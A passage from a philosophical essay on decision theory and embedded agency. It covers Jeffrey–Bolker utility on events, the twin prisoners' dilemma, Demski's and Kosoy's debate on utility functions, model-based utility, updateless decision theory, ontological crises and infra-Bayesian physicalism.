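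The two descriptions can even differ on which event is more likely. If X had started with probability 0.4 and utility 1.5, and not X with probability 0.6 and utility −1, the same change would have raised the probability of X to 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites a theorem that two probability functions on these infinite collections of events must be identical if they order all events by likelihood in the same way. So whenever the preferences allow two different functions, those functions order at least two events differently.

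Savage would settle the matter by offering the agent a choice between a prize if X happens and the same prize if it doesn't. This works only if the prize is worth the same in both cases. The impartiality test fixes the relative probabilities of equally good events, but it doesn't help here because X is better than its opposite. Events with utility 0 keep their exact probabilities, so if the agent doesn't care how a coin lands, the probability of heads stays at one half.

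Economists who accept only what choices reveal have reason to dislike this result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests may be a main reason most of them have ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, because reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to determine what someone believes. We can restore uniqueness by adding the agent's judgments about which events are more likely, as Joyce proposes, or by including preferences about conditionals such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled", as Richard Bradley does. Herrmann and colleagues instead see the lack of uniqueness as a kind of imprecision already in the framework.

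Joyce's position seems the strongest. Once we drop Savage's preferences about acts that no one could perform, the walker's preferences among possible events don't make it true that her probability of rain is exactly 0.6. The claim may still be true, but it needs support from something else, such as her own judgments of likelihood.

### Unbounded utilities

Preferences fix probabilities completely in only one case, when utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any *c* other than 0 would then make 1 + cU negative for some event. With *c* fixed at 0, only the unit of utility is left to choose. Broome remarks that nobody has given an intuitive account of what such preferences are like. They cannot include a best or a worst event, but preferences with bounded utilities can also lack both.

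The St. Petersburg gamble leads Savage's followers to rule out unbounded utilities, but it doesn't force Jeffrey and Bolker to do so. Nobody can construct the gamble in their theory, because the theory doesn't allow events to be given new probabilities. Suppose that, for each positive whole number *n*, the agent has a possible future with utility 2ⁿ and probability 4⁻ⁿ. Each of these futures contributes 2⁻ⁿ to her expected utility, so the sum is finite. The St. Petersburg gamble would require them to have probability 2⁻ⁿ instead.

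But if the agent herself gave them probability 2⁻ⁿ, ν would be infinite and her preferences would violate the averaging axiom. So the theory doesn't help an agent like de Blanc's, whose own prior makes its expected utilities infinite.

Unbounded utility also need not mean that anything is immensely desirable. Suppose utilities get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. If we choose *a* = 1 and *c* = −1, a utility of 0.5 becomes 1, 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.99 becomes 99. The new scale has no upper limit, but the preferences are the same as before. The probability of the event whose utility was 0.99 falls to a hundredth of what it was.

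### The twin dilemma with conditional probabilities

In the twin prisoners' dilemma, "I act nice" and "my twin acts nice" are both events, and each is evidence for the other. Suppose that whichever act you choose, your twin will choose the same one with probability 0.9. The two utilities are

nice: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

nasty: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

The outside chooser also gets both figures, but for different probabilities that your twin is nice. She holds that probability fixed, so she does not compare them. With these payoffs, acting nice has the higher conditional expected utility whenever the chance of a match is above 7/11, or about 64 per cent.

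*Evidential decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act with the highest utility in Jeffrey's sense. Causal decision theorists object that it confuses evidence with influence. Acting nice gives you good evidence that your twin will too, but it does not cause your twin to do so. Broome reports that most people accept this objection, and he regards it as serious because the dilemma is so common. The evidential rule also seems to favour joining the union and keeping the money supply constant, even though the worker and the government would gain by doing the opposite.

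The objection, though, applies only to the rule, which Herrmann and colleagues separate from the idea of attaching probabilities and utilities to events. A causal theorist can use the same events and preferences but calculate an act's value from probabilities that reflect the act's influence. Causal theorists also had a reason to be interested in Bolker's work. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) acknowledged that the main weakness in the foundations of causal theory had always been the lack of a comparable theorem, and that this seemed to count strongly in favour of its evidential rival. He set out to supply one.

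Broome instead accepts that you ought to act nasty, but says it would be better for you if you acted nice. Suppose you think you are equally likely to do either. Your prospects are then worth 3.05, the average of 4.5 and 1.6. If you learn that you will act nice, they rise by 1.45, and you have good reason to be pleased, since your twin will probably be nice too. Utility in Jeffrey's sense measures how good a piece of news is, including news about your own acts.

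Broome therefore distinguishes two senses of "prefer". In the *decisional* sense, you prefer the act you ought to choose, which in his view is the nasty one. In the *valuational* sense, you prefer whichever event would be better, so you prefer that you act nice. Your twin has the same valuational preference about your act. Broome uses the valuational sense when he combines the preferences of a group, because he wants everyone to be able to rank the same events, including the acts of individuals.

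Causal theory has no place for the valuational sense, and Broome counts this as an advantage for Jeffrey's theory. It would plainly be better if the government kept the money supply constant, even if expanding it is the right decision given what the public already expects. Broome grants that valuation must eventually connect with decision, since we value things in order to have reasons for choosing, but the connection can be indirect. A government may first work out how good various events would be for its citizens and only then decide what to do.

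This works well for someone assessing the acts of others. It is less helpful to the person in the dilemma, who may agree that her acting nice would be excellent news and still want to know how to act. A convinced evidential theorist will also say that Broome has conceded too much, because in the theorist's view the comparison of 4.5 with 1.6 already settles how to act.

### Expectations without whole worlds

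In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against reductive utility. He thinks an agent can do without a utility function on worlds. He points out that Jeffrey and Bolker define utility directly on events. They require the utilities of events to be consistent with one another, but they don't derive them from anything more basic. A world would have to be an event so specific that it settled every question. Atomlessness implies that there are no such events, because any event can be made more specific.

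Demski thinks this view is closer to how people reason. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations about particular propositions. On this view, tables and quarks also have equal status, because an agent infers both from experience. Someone who already cares about events involving tables can learn about quarks and add events involving quarks to what she cares about.

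We can attach utility to events without abandoning worlds. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) start with states that describe everything, including the consequences for the agent. They define desirability on sets of these states and derive probabilities and conditional expected utilities from axioms that partly resemble Bolker's. Demski later said that he had combined several separate points for illustration. One can define beliefs on events, define utilities on events, and drop the assumption that an agent must be able to compute a world's utility.

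His example for the last of these is a button. You get 10 units of utility if you ever press it, no matter when, and −10 if you never do. On any given day, you lose nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if you wait forever, you get −10.

Write a whole history as an endless row of digits, with a 1 for the day on which you press the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates the utility of the history can look for a 1 and return 10 when it finds one. But if every digit is 0, it will go on looking forever. It can't stop after a million zeros and return −10, because the next digit might be a 1. So no program can calculate this utility for every history, and anyone who insists on computable utilities has to reject the preference. (The same utility function also breaks Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition, since no finite beginning without a 1 narrows its value down.)

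An agent who works with expectations doesn't need to evaluate an endless history. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. At the start her expected utility is 0. After *n* days without a press, she conditions on not having pressed it, and her probability of ever pressing it becomes 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). Her expected utility falls to about −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. These figures are easy to calculate and consistent with one another, as Jeffrey's theory requires. Pressing the button today has utility 10, so she will press it at once.

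Demski acknowledges that this is a very easy version of the problem. The agent may not be able to work out what she will do, even if she knows the program that governs her behaviour. For such cases he turns to *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities can change with further thought as well as with new observations. In Demski's summary, the agent may revise her expectations however she likes, provided that no one can too easily exploit them with bets that guarantee her a loss. She then keeps estimating utility and never needs a function that gives its exact value.

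Logical induction can also go wrong here. If each day of waiting brings a small benefit, the agent may keep believing that she will eventually press the button, but never press it. Her belief is coherent but false, and logical induction does not guarantee that she will reach the truth about such questions. Demski thinks we might strongly object if a system we built behaved this way, and he leaves open how to correct it.

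### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Demski's essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, in which users of the forum reassessed older essays, and her review won a prize. She agrees that an agent shouldn't have to express everything it cares about in the language of fundamental physics, but she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer at best a hint of a solution. A full theory would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change their desirability, and prove something about how well such an agent does. Demski expects logical induction to provide all this, but Kosoy thinks he hasn't shown that it can. She adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a different theory of agents within a physical world, deals with the problem while keeping a utility function.

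This objection is fair. Bolker's axioms apply to any suitable collection of events, so they do not determine which events an agent should recognize. When the walker adds events about quarks, she still has to decide how they relate to the tables she cares about.

Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utilities, since theorists don't yet fully understand the computable ones. And she shows that conditional expectations can be just as hard to compute. Suppose someone generates a computer program by tossing a coin for each of its digits, and a machine presses the button on round *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any particular round by checking every possibility, because a program can read only a limited number of its own digits in *n* steps. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that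 a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary precision.

We call this number Ω. The expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, so no algorithm can compute that either. Waiting doesn't make the probability computable. If Ωₙ is the probability of a press in the first *n* rounds, then after *n* rounds without one, the probability of a later press is (Ω − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ). We can compute Ωₙ, so if we could compute this ratio, we could compute Ω from it.

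Demski's easy calculation therefore depended on a convenient choice of probabilities. He can answer that logical induction requires only reasonable estimates, and running more programs for longer does give ever better lower bounds on Ω. But no algorithm can always determine how close those bounds are, and logical induction is not guaranteed to converge to the truth about uncomputable questions. The case for defining utility on events must rely on that approach's other advantages, which do not depend on the button.

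## The view that utility is a function of the whole physical world

In the third position, an agent cares about how the world goes, not only about what it learns of the world. Someone who wants her grandchildren to flourish, for example, wants them to flourish even after she has died and can no longer hear about it. Utilities are therefore assigned to complete histories of the world, which include the agent's own body, thoughts and choices. Given a prior over these histories, the agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility.

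In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues against a version of this view on which utilities must also be computable. That requirement causes the trouble with the button, and holders of the view can drop it. But the view still requires that no uncertainty about utility remain once all the physical facts are known. So if someone cares about beauty, her utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of particles.

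Perhaps an agent doesn't need to inspect the whole world, which it couldn't do anyway. John Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that an agent can maximize a utility function without ever evaluating it in full, because it only has to know how utility changes with the things its actions affect. For example, a donor choosing between two clinics may care about every stranger on Earth, but most of them will fare the same whichever clinic she picks. If her utility is a sum over people, the terms for those people cancel when she compares the clinics.

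Versions of the view differ in how much of the agent they leave outside the world.

### Utility computed from a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2011, published in 2012) leaves most of the agent outside the world. Those who defend treating the agent as an outside chooser use its proposal against the delusion box. The agent still sends actions to the world and receives observations from it, but utility now depends on the world that produces those observations. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges how happy they are from his mental model. Watching a film changes his observations a great deal, but it updates only his models of make-believe worlds.

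His agent works in two stages. From its history *h* of actions and observations it first picks the single most probable model of the environment, and then it averages utility over what may be going on inside that model:

q₀ = the program q with the highest P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z).

Here |*q*| is the length of a program in bits and *z* is a possible history of the model's hidden states. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives these observations a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair-coin program gives them a probability of 0.125, so the fair-coin program ranks higher if it is even one bit shorter.

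The designer must write the utility function before the agent learns any model. This is easy in chess, because the designer can also supply the model, but impossible in a wholly unknown environment. The physical world is an intermediate case, in which the designer can write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", for the agent to match to some structure in the model it learns.

Hibbard tests the idea on an environment with three switches, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The switch *s* comes on if exactly one of *r* and *v* was on, except that this rule fails one time in a hundred. The agent sees *s* and *v*, and it gets 1 unit of utility whenever it guesses *r* correctly. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees. If it has learned the right model and doesn't overwrite its observations,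 it always knows *r*, because *r* repeats the *s* it saw one step before. If it does overwrite them, it has to rely on the fallible rule. Its chance of a correct guess would then drop to 0.99 by the second step and keep falling towards one half, so the agent chooses not to overwrite its observations.

The example depends on chance, because in a deterministic environment an agent that had learned the right model would have no further reason to look. Hibbard gives examples but no general proof, and he assumes that the specification "the switch that the agent doesn't observe" matches exactly one thing in the model. His agent is also still not part of its own model, which takes actions as inputs. In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard discusses agents with limited resources whose behaviour others may predict, and proposes that such agents model themselves.

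### The agent as bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary in two steps. They begin by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment returns the program that it will actually run, which may be different. Actions and observations no longer need separate channels, because the environment can change the agent's memory directly. But a machine outside the world still runs the program. Orseau and Ring then let the environment do the computing as well, so that the agent has only as much time and memory as its world provides. Their formula for the best agent is

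π* = arg max(π₁) V(π₁), where π₁ has at most *l* bits

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The string π₁ is the agent's initial program, and πₜ is what the relevant part of the world contains at step *t*. The function ρ gives the probability of each next state of that part, *u* is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1. The second line adds the utility of the present step to the value of all later steps and averages over the possible next states.

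AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every step, whereas this one takes a single maximum, over the initial bits, after which the world runs without further maximization. This formula can therefore represent the hammer blow that AIXI could not, as one more way for π to change.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square block of cells, some of which form a pattern called its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step the heart survives, and moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy it. Suppose one initial block's heart has a 0.5 probability of surviving each step, and another's has a 0.9 probability because the block can dodge or deflect the moving patterns. The expected numbers of steps survived are 1 and 9, so the second block is better. It doesn't have to contain a representation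 of the utility function. The block may also drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings, and *u* may instead count the live cells on the entire grid. At this limit, the agent is only a string of bits on the world's tape, which the world's computation uses like any other bits.

Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who write the initial program make a real choice, and they add that programmers are part of the environment too. Their formula ranks designs but doesn't determine what an agent that is already running should do. As with Russell and Subramanian's bounded agents, the chooser treated as outside the world is now the designer rather than the agent.

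Orseau and Ring see one benefit in this. An embedded agent changes the world even by calculating the consequences of its acts, so its reasoning has to refer to itself. They don't need a theory of how it should do so, because the best initial program will handle self-reference as well as its environment requires. But someone still has to find that program, and self-reference can go badly wrong. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their own future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, naive approaches can let such an agent put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring also admit that they know far too little about ρ, their symbol for the universe we live in.

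### Updateless decision theory

In Wei Dai's theory, the agent is part of the world and still makes a choice. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory*, the agent's decision in causal decision theory is "magic" because nothing in the model of the world causes it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as a computation, S, and the physical universe as a larger program that runs S. S takes an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, which is the agent's decision. The agent examines the larger program and works out how the program's execution would differ depending on S's output for X.

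An agent that doesn't know which program the universe is can have preferences about many candidate programs. In the simple case, it gives each program a probability and each possible run of that program a utility. Dai also allows utility to depend on all the programs together, so an agent could want something to happen in one world only if it doesn't happen in another. No agent can deduce everything about a large program, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for the consequences of each output. He calls the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a placeholder.

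Dai's agent keeps every world at its original weight instead of conditioning on its observations, but it can reach the same answers as an agent that conditions. In one of his examples, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the agent states a probability for red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Each possible order of the balls is a world. Suppose the agent's input is that the first ball was red. In half of the worlds the first ball was white, so the agent's response to this input doesn't affect them. In the other half, the second ball is red four times out of nine. A logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probability matches the frequency, so the agent answers 4/9, as it would if it had conditioned. The two methods can disagree when the agent's answer also affects worlds that conflict with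 its observations.

In the 2009 version, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received. Dai amended this in 2010, so that the agent chooses a whole policy. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, one with a red card and the other with a blue one, and both win a prize if they press different buttons. The copy that sees red has no reason to prefer the left button or the right, because everything depends on what the other copy does on seeing blue. A policy settles both acts at once, and "left on red, right on blue" always wins. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

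EU(f) = Σ(E) M(f, E) × U(E),

where *E* is a way for the world programs to run and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that they run that way if the agent implements *f*. The agent can find the best policy before it receives any input, and afterwards it only has to look up its response.

### A world built out of choices

An informal proposal on an internet forum goes further and describes the world itself as a series of choices. A candidate universe is a rule that takes the current state and the latest choice and returns the next state and the next agent to choose. An agent consists only of some observations and the code it runs, so a person counts as a new agent each time she makes a choice.

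To evaluate a policy, the algorithm runs each universe from the start. Whenever the next agent has the same code as the algorithm, the algorithm fills in the choice that the policy gives for that agent's observations. For any other agent, it runs that agent's own code. The result is a "block universe", a complete list of the states, agents and choices in that universe's history. The utility function assigns each list a bounded number, perhaps based on how well the agents in it fare. The algorithm averages these numbers over universes, weighted by prior probability, and picks the policy with the highest average. It uses its own observations only after this, to look up which choice the policy gives for them. It needs no reward signal and doesn't have to work out which of several identical agents it is.

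The proposal is some pseudocode with a few questions and answers, and it received no replies. The agents in its candidate universes are already marked, whereas someone would have to find them in a physical description. Its test for what counts as a copy is also very strict, as the twin dilemma shows.

### The twin dilemma with one policy for both

Suppose you and your twin run the same code and receive the same input. No policy then makes one of you nice and the other nasty. Two of the four cells in the table drop out, and the policies have the values

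nice: 5

nasty: 1.

The outside chooser used the same probability *p* that the twin is nice in both calculations. Here that probability is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, because a single computation produces both acts. A utility function on world histories would have to specify whose payoff counts, and two identical programs cannot specify different people. Whose payoff counts makes no difference in this case, because the two players' payoffs are equal in each remaining cell.

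Human twins don't run identical code, but Dai's theory can allow for this because the output of S has consequences for any program logically related to S. If your mathematical intuition assigns probability 0.9 to your twin's program matching your output, whichever act you choose, the values are 4.5 and 1.6, as in Jeffrey's theory, but for a different reason. Jeffrey's agent treats her act as a sign of what her twin will do, while Dai's agent treats the two acts as consequences of related mathematical facts. Under the block-universe algorithm, by contrast, a twin whose program contains one extra line that does nothing counts as a different agent with a fixed response, so the outside chooser's argument for acting nasty applies again.

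A comment below Dai's essay raises a harder case, in which two people each write a program and the programs play the dilemma once, without access to each other's code. If it is rational for the people to defect, each seems to have good reason to write a program that defects, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless design. Whether the programs should cooperate then depends on how closely the two programmers' reasoning is linked, which the example doesn't specify.

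Many philosophers would reject even the calculation for identical twins. *On Functional Decision Theory* presents the standard view of a similar case, in which you can see the contents of two boxes and may take one or both. The second box always holds a thousand dollars, and a good predictor has usually put a million in the first only for people who would take just that one. The standard view is that you should take both, because that gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the first. On this view, taking both is rational even though most people who do so leave with only a thousand dollars. The outside chooser's case for acting nasty rests on the same reasoning.

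Dai can answer that "my twin is nice and I am nasty" describes no possible run of the program, so its payoff of 7 shouldn't enter into the decision. His critic can reply that a choice always involves imagining some things that won't happen. The critic imagines changing one person's movement while the rest of the world stays the same, whereas Dai imagines changing the output of a computation wherever it occurs. Physics alone doesn't settle which is right, since neither changes what actually happens.

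### When the old objects disappear

All these versions assume that someone can express what an agent values in terms of the world's basic description. Hibbard assumes that algorithms exist for matching specifications to a model, and Dai calls translating preferences faithfully a major open problem.

Suppose an agent believes in classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear among the basic things. The agent now faces the same kind of ontological crisis as Emmy. It cannot make plans until it has given its goal a meaning in the new model, as de Blanc explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent that cared only about its percepts would avoid the problem, but de Blanc rejects this solution because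 its builders care about what happens in the world.

His own method is to look for a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The utility of a new state is the utility of the old state it maps to, or the probability-weighted average of their utilities if it maps to several.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the map that his program found. The third column gives the utilities for the agent's goal, and the fourth gives them for a different goal, under which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

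| New cell | Old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each cell further right is worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as one would hope.

The program chose this map, along with a second one from old states to new, so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible. To check the fit, we can move one cell to the right from the middle of the new corridor. In the new model this always leads to cell 4. If we instead translate the middle cell into the old model, move right there and translate the result back, we get cell 3 with probability 0.14, cell 4 with 0.36 and cell 5 with 0.50. The program tries to minimize all such discrepancies, as well as differences in what the agent would see, using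 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

The two models agree almost perfectly about the ends of the corridor, so a goal about the ends carries over unchanged, while a goal about one of the middle cells would have become less precise. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it is too slow for large ones. It also uses only the structure and predictions of the two models. That seems reasonable for a corridor, but people may care a great deal about distinctions that hardly affect their predictions.

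### What our concepts point to

Wentworth gives a more general account of the difficulty. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In a statistical model these are latent variables, and even unlimited sensory data may not be enough to determine their values. People also want these variables to have the right values in reality, not just in their estimates. But a latent variable belongs to somebody's model of the world, and it may not correspond to anything in the world itself. For example, someone might want ghosts to really be happy even though ghosts do not exist.

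The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth describes a machine that tries to learn what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds. She ranks worlds low when the pictures include mass graves, but she overlooks massacres that the pictures leave out. The machine may conclude that she prefers massacres to stay out of the news. Calling this a mistake assumes that her concept of a massacre refers to something beyond her own estimates. Studying her behaviour more closely would not be enough either, because she may care about strangers whom she can never affect, and none of her choices will show it.

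A machine built to help a person could use her model of the world, but then it will share her errors. If it uses a more accurate model, that model may not contain the variables her utility depends on. Wentworth sees some hope in concepts like "tree". Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about the others, so even an alien with very different ideas would have reason to notice the pattern.

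Wentworth deliberately uses a textbook agent with a firm boundary between itself and the world, so the pointers problem does not result from embedding. It is not unique to the third position either, since Savage's consequences and Jeffrey's events can also be about ghosts. But the problem is harder to postpone when utility is defined on physical configurations. A utility function on arrangements of quarks has to specify from the start how tables are related to quarks, whereas Jeffrey's agent can put off deciding this.

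### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, set out in full the theory that Kosoy mentioned in her review of Demski's essay. They begin by criticizing AIXI. No observer has a special place in the laws of physics, so a hypothesis that predicts an agent's percepts needs "bridge rules" in addition to those laws. These rules specify where the agent is, how physical states become the pixels of its camera, and how its outputs become movements.

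Kosoy and Appel argue that even if these rules take few bits to write down and a good predictor would soon learn them, extra bits can slow an agent that has to act far more than one that only predicts. If an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password, the time it needs can double with every additional bit.

Their solution is to let utility depend on which computations the universe runs and what those computations output. Physicists may replace atoms with fields and fields with something else, but on any theory we can ask whether the universe runs a given program. Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, along with beliefs about how those states relate to the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which facts about computations are physically manifest. For example, if physics depended on only the first digit of pi,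 only that digit would be manifest. The agent locates itself in the universe by working out which inputs its own source code runs on.

Ordinary probabilities are not enough for this. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, any universe is consistent with that result, so the universe appears to be running the sum everywhere. Kosoy and Appel therefore describe beliefs by sets of probability distributions, somewhat as Wyeth and Hutter do for missing probability. An agent can then be thoroughly uncertain about what a program outputs, and so can ask what difference the output makes to the physical world. This approach also suits an agent too small to contain a complete description of its world.

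The theory solves the problem of changing models by stipulation. Kosoy explains that it takes facts about computations as the correct vocabulary and includes ways to translate other vocabularies into it. This works well for someone who cares about thoughts and experiences, if those are computations, but someone who cares about tables or forests still has to say which computations she means, so the pointers problem remains for her.

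The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Its *monotonicity principle* requires that an outcome never gets worse when more facts about computations become manifest. Roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better. Kosoy's example is a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The possible outcomes are neither experience, only red, only green, or both. Under the principle, no outcome can be worse than "neither" or better than "both". Utilities of 0, 3, 5 and 6, in that order, satisfy it. But suppose the red room is a torture chamber and the agent's utilities are 0, −10, 5 and −5. These violate the principle because adding the red room experience makes the outcome worse, with or without the green one.

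So the total destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome. Creating another world that has no contact with ours can never be bad on balance, whatever happens in it. For selfish agents, nothing is worse than death, and extra copies of themselves can never harm them.

A reader objected that people easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the end of the universe, and asked how the framework could model them. Kosoy replied that she didn't know, but listed some possibilities. Another reader suggested that evolution gave our ancestors an overwhelming aversion to certain kinds of suffering, and that a preference for not existing is an accidental by-product. This may explain the preference, but it gives a person in agony no reason to think the preference is mistaken. About a year after publication, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.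 Every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", but the theory was still her best guess at how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

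## Can an agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

Jeffrey's walker gives a probability to taking the umbrella as well as to rain, while Savage's walker gives probabilities only to things outside her control. Both can predict other people's choices and their own choices for next week. They differ over *act credences*, the probabilities an agent gives to acts while she is still deciding whether to perform them.

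Isaac Levi argues against assigning probabilities to one's own acts with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz separates two versions of this idea in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing never assigns any of her options a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that she assigns them no probabilities at all.

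If the strong thesis is right, you can't assign probabilities to some other events either. Suppose your twin will be nice with probability 0.9 if you are nice and 0.1 if you are nasty. If you also think she will be nice with probability 0.74, you must think you will be nice with probability 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. So if you can't have a probability for your own act, you can't have one for hers.

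Levi accepts this and concludes that cases with a good predictor are not proper decision problems, and that causal and evidential decision theory do not conflict in them. In these cases, we usually know how often people do what the predictor predicted. To work out how likely each prediction is given each act, we also need to know how likely the predictions are in the first place, and those figures together determine a probability for the act. Rabinowicz thinks the lack of act probabilities matters less, because an evidential theorist needs the probability of each consequence given each act, and she can have that without a probability for the act itself. But she would need weaker axioms than Jeffrey's, which give every event a probability.

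### Bets on one's own act

The main argument for the strong thesis starts from Frank Ramsey's idea that a person's willingness to act on a belief measures how strongly she holds it. Suppose a bet pays 10 units of utility if it rains, and the walker is equally willing to buy or sell it for 6. Her *betting rate* for rain is then 6/10, and on Ramsey's approach this is also her probability for rain.

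Suppose a woman is choosing between a film and a concert, and she prefers the film by 4 units. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she goes to the concert. The net gain of 5 outweighs her preference for the film, so it seems she should buy the bet and go to the concert. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the price is still two thirds of the prize, but the gain is only 2, so she should turn it down. A bet that costs 95 and pays 100 also brings a gain of 5, so she should accept it, although the price is now 95 per cent of the prize. Her choices depend on the gain and not on the odds, so we can't infer from the odds she accepts how likely she thinks she is to go to the concert.

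Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain the result with a row of switches that an agent can set as she likes. If each switch accepts or declines a bet on the weather, her settings show what she believes about the weather. But a bet on a switch's position is just a reward for setting it that way.

Levi's version combines the bet and the act into one choice. Suppose the film is worth 4 and the concert 0, and a bet on the film costs 9 and pays 10.

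| | Buy the bet | Decline the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to the film** | 4 + 10 − 9 = 5 | 4 |
| **Go to the concert** | 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 |

The best combination is to buy the bet and go to the film. This is true even at a price of 9.99, and at 10 she loses nothing by buying. Her betting rate for the film is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will go to the film, and Levi holds that an act someone is certain she won't perform is no longer among her options. Only the best act would then be left to choose. The principles of rational choice would never rule anything out, so there would be no point in having them. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, avoids this result by rejecting act credences, though he doesn't claim that it is contradictory.

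Spohn also has a simpler argument, which is that act credences are idle. A person picks the act she likes most, however likely she is to pick it. Causal decision theorists agree that an act's own probability has no place in its evaluation. In the formula that Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives for their theory, the value of an act A is

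U(A) = Σ(K) P(K) × u(A, K),

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. P(A) doesn't appear. It doesn't appear in evidential calculations of this kind either. Acting nice towards your twin was worth 4.5 whether you thought yourself likely to do it or not.

### Replies to the betting and idleness arguments

Rabinowicz grants that we can't use ordinary bets to measure an agent's credences about her own acts, because the offer of a bet gives her a new reason to act. He concludes that betting rates are sometimes a poor measure of probability, not that she has no such credences. He also points out that offering someone a bet on which film she will see next week could change which one she chooses. If that meant she had no probability for the choice, people could hardly ever predict their own future choices, which Levi thinks they can do. We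 could avoid the problem for future acts by imagining a bet that the agent forgets as soon as she has made it, but this wouldn't work for a present act because she would have no time to forget.

Rabinowicz therefore describes a different kind of bet. The agent agrees on a price and a prize, and the other party then decides whether she must buy the bet or sell it. She doesn't know which it will be, so the agreement doesn't give her a reason to act either way. Suppose her probability of going to the film is 0.7 and the prize is 10. At a price of 7, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 6 she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell, and at a price of 8 she expects to lose 1 if she has to buy. If she judges agreements by the worst case, she will accept only the price of 7, which reveals her probability of 0.7. Rabinowicz admits that the method is hardly practical, because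 any hint about what the other party will demand gives her a motive again. Still, it shows that we can connect an act credence to a disposition to bet without the bet influencing the act.

He argues against Levi's table that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A driver behind a slow lorry may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but she won't accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Similarly, if the filmgoer has any doubt that she will go, she may refuse to pay 10 for a bet that pays 10 if she does.

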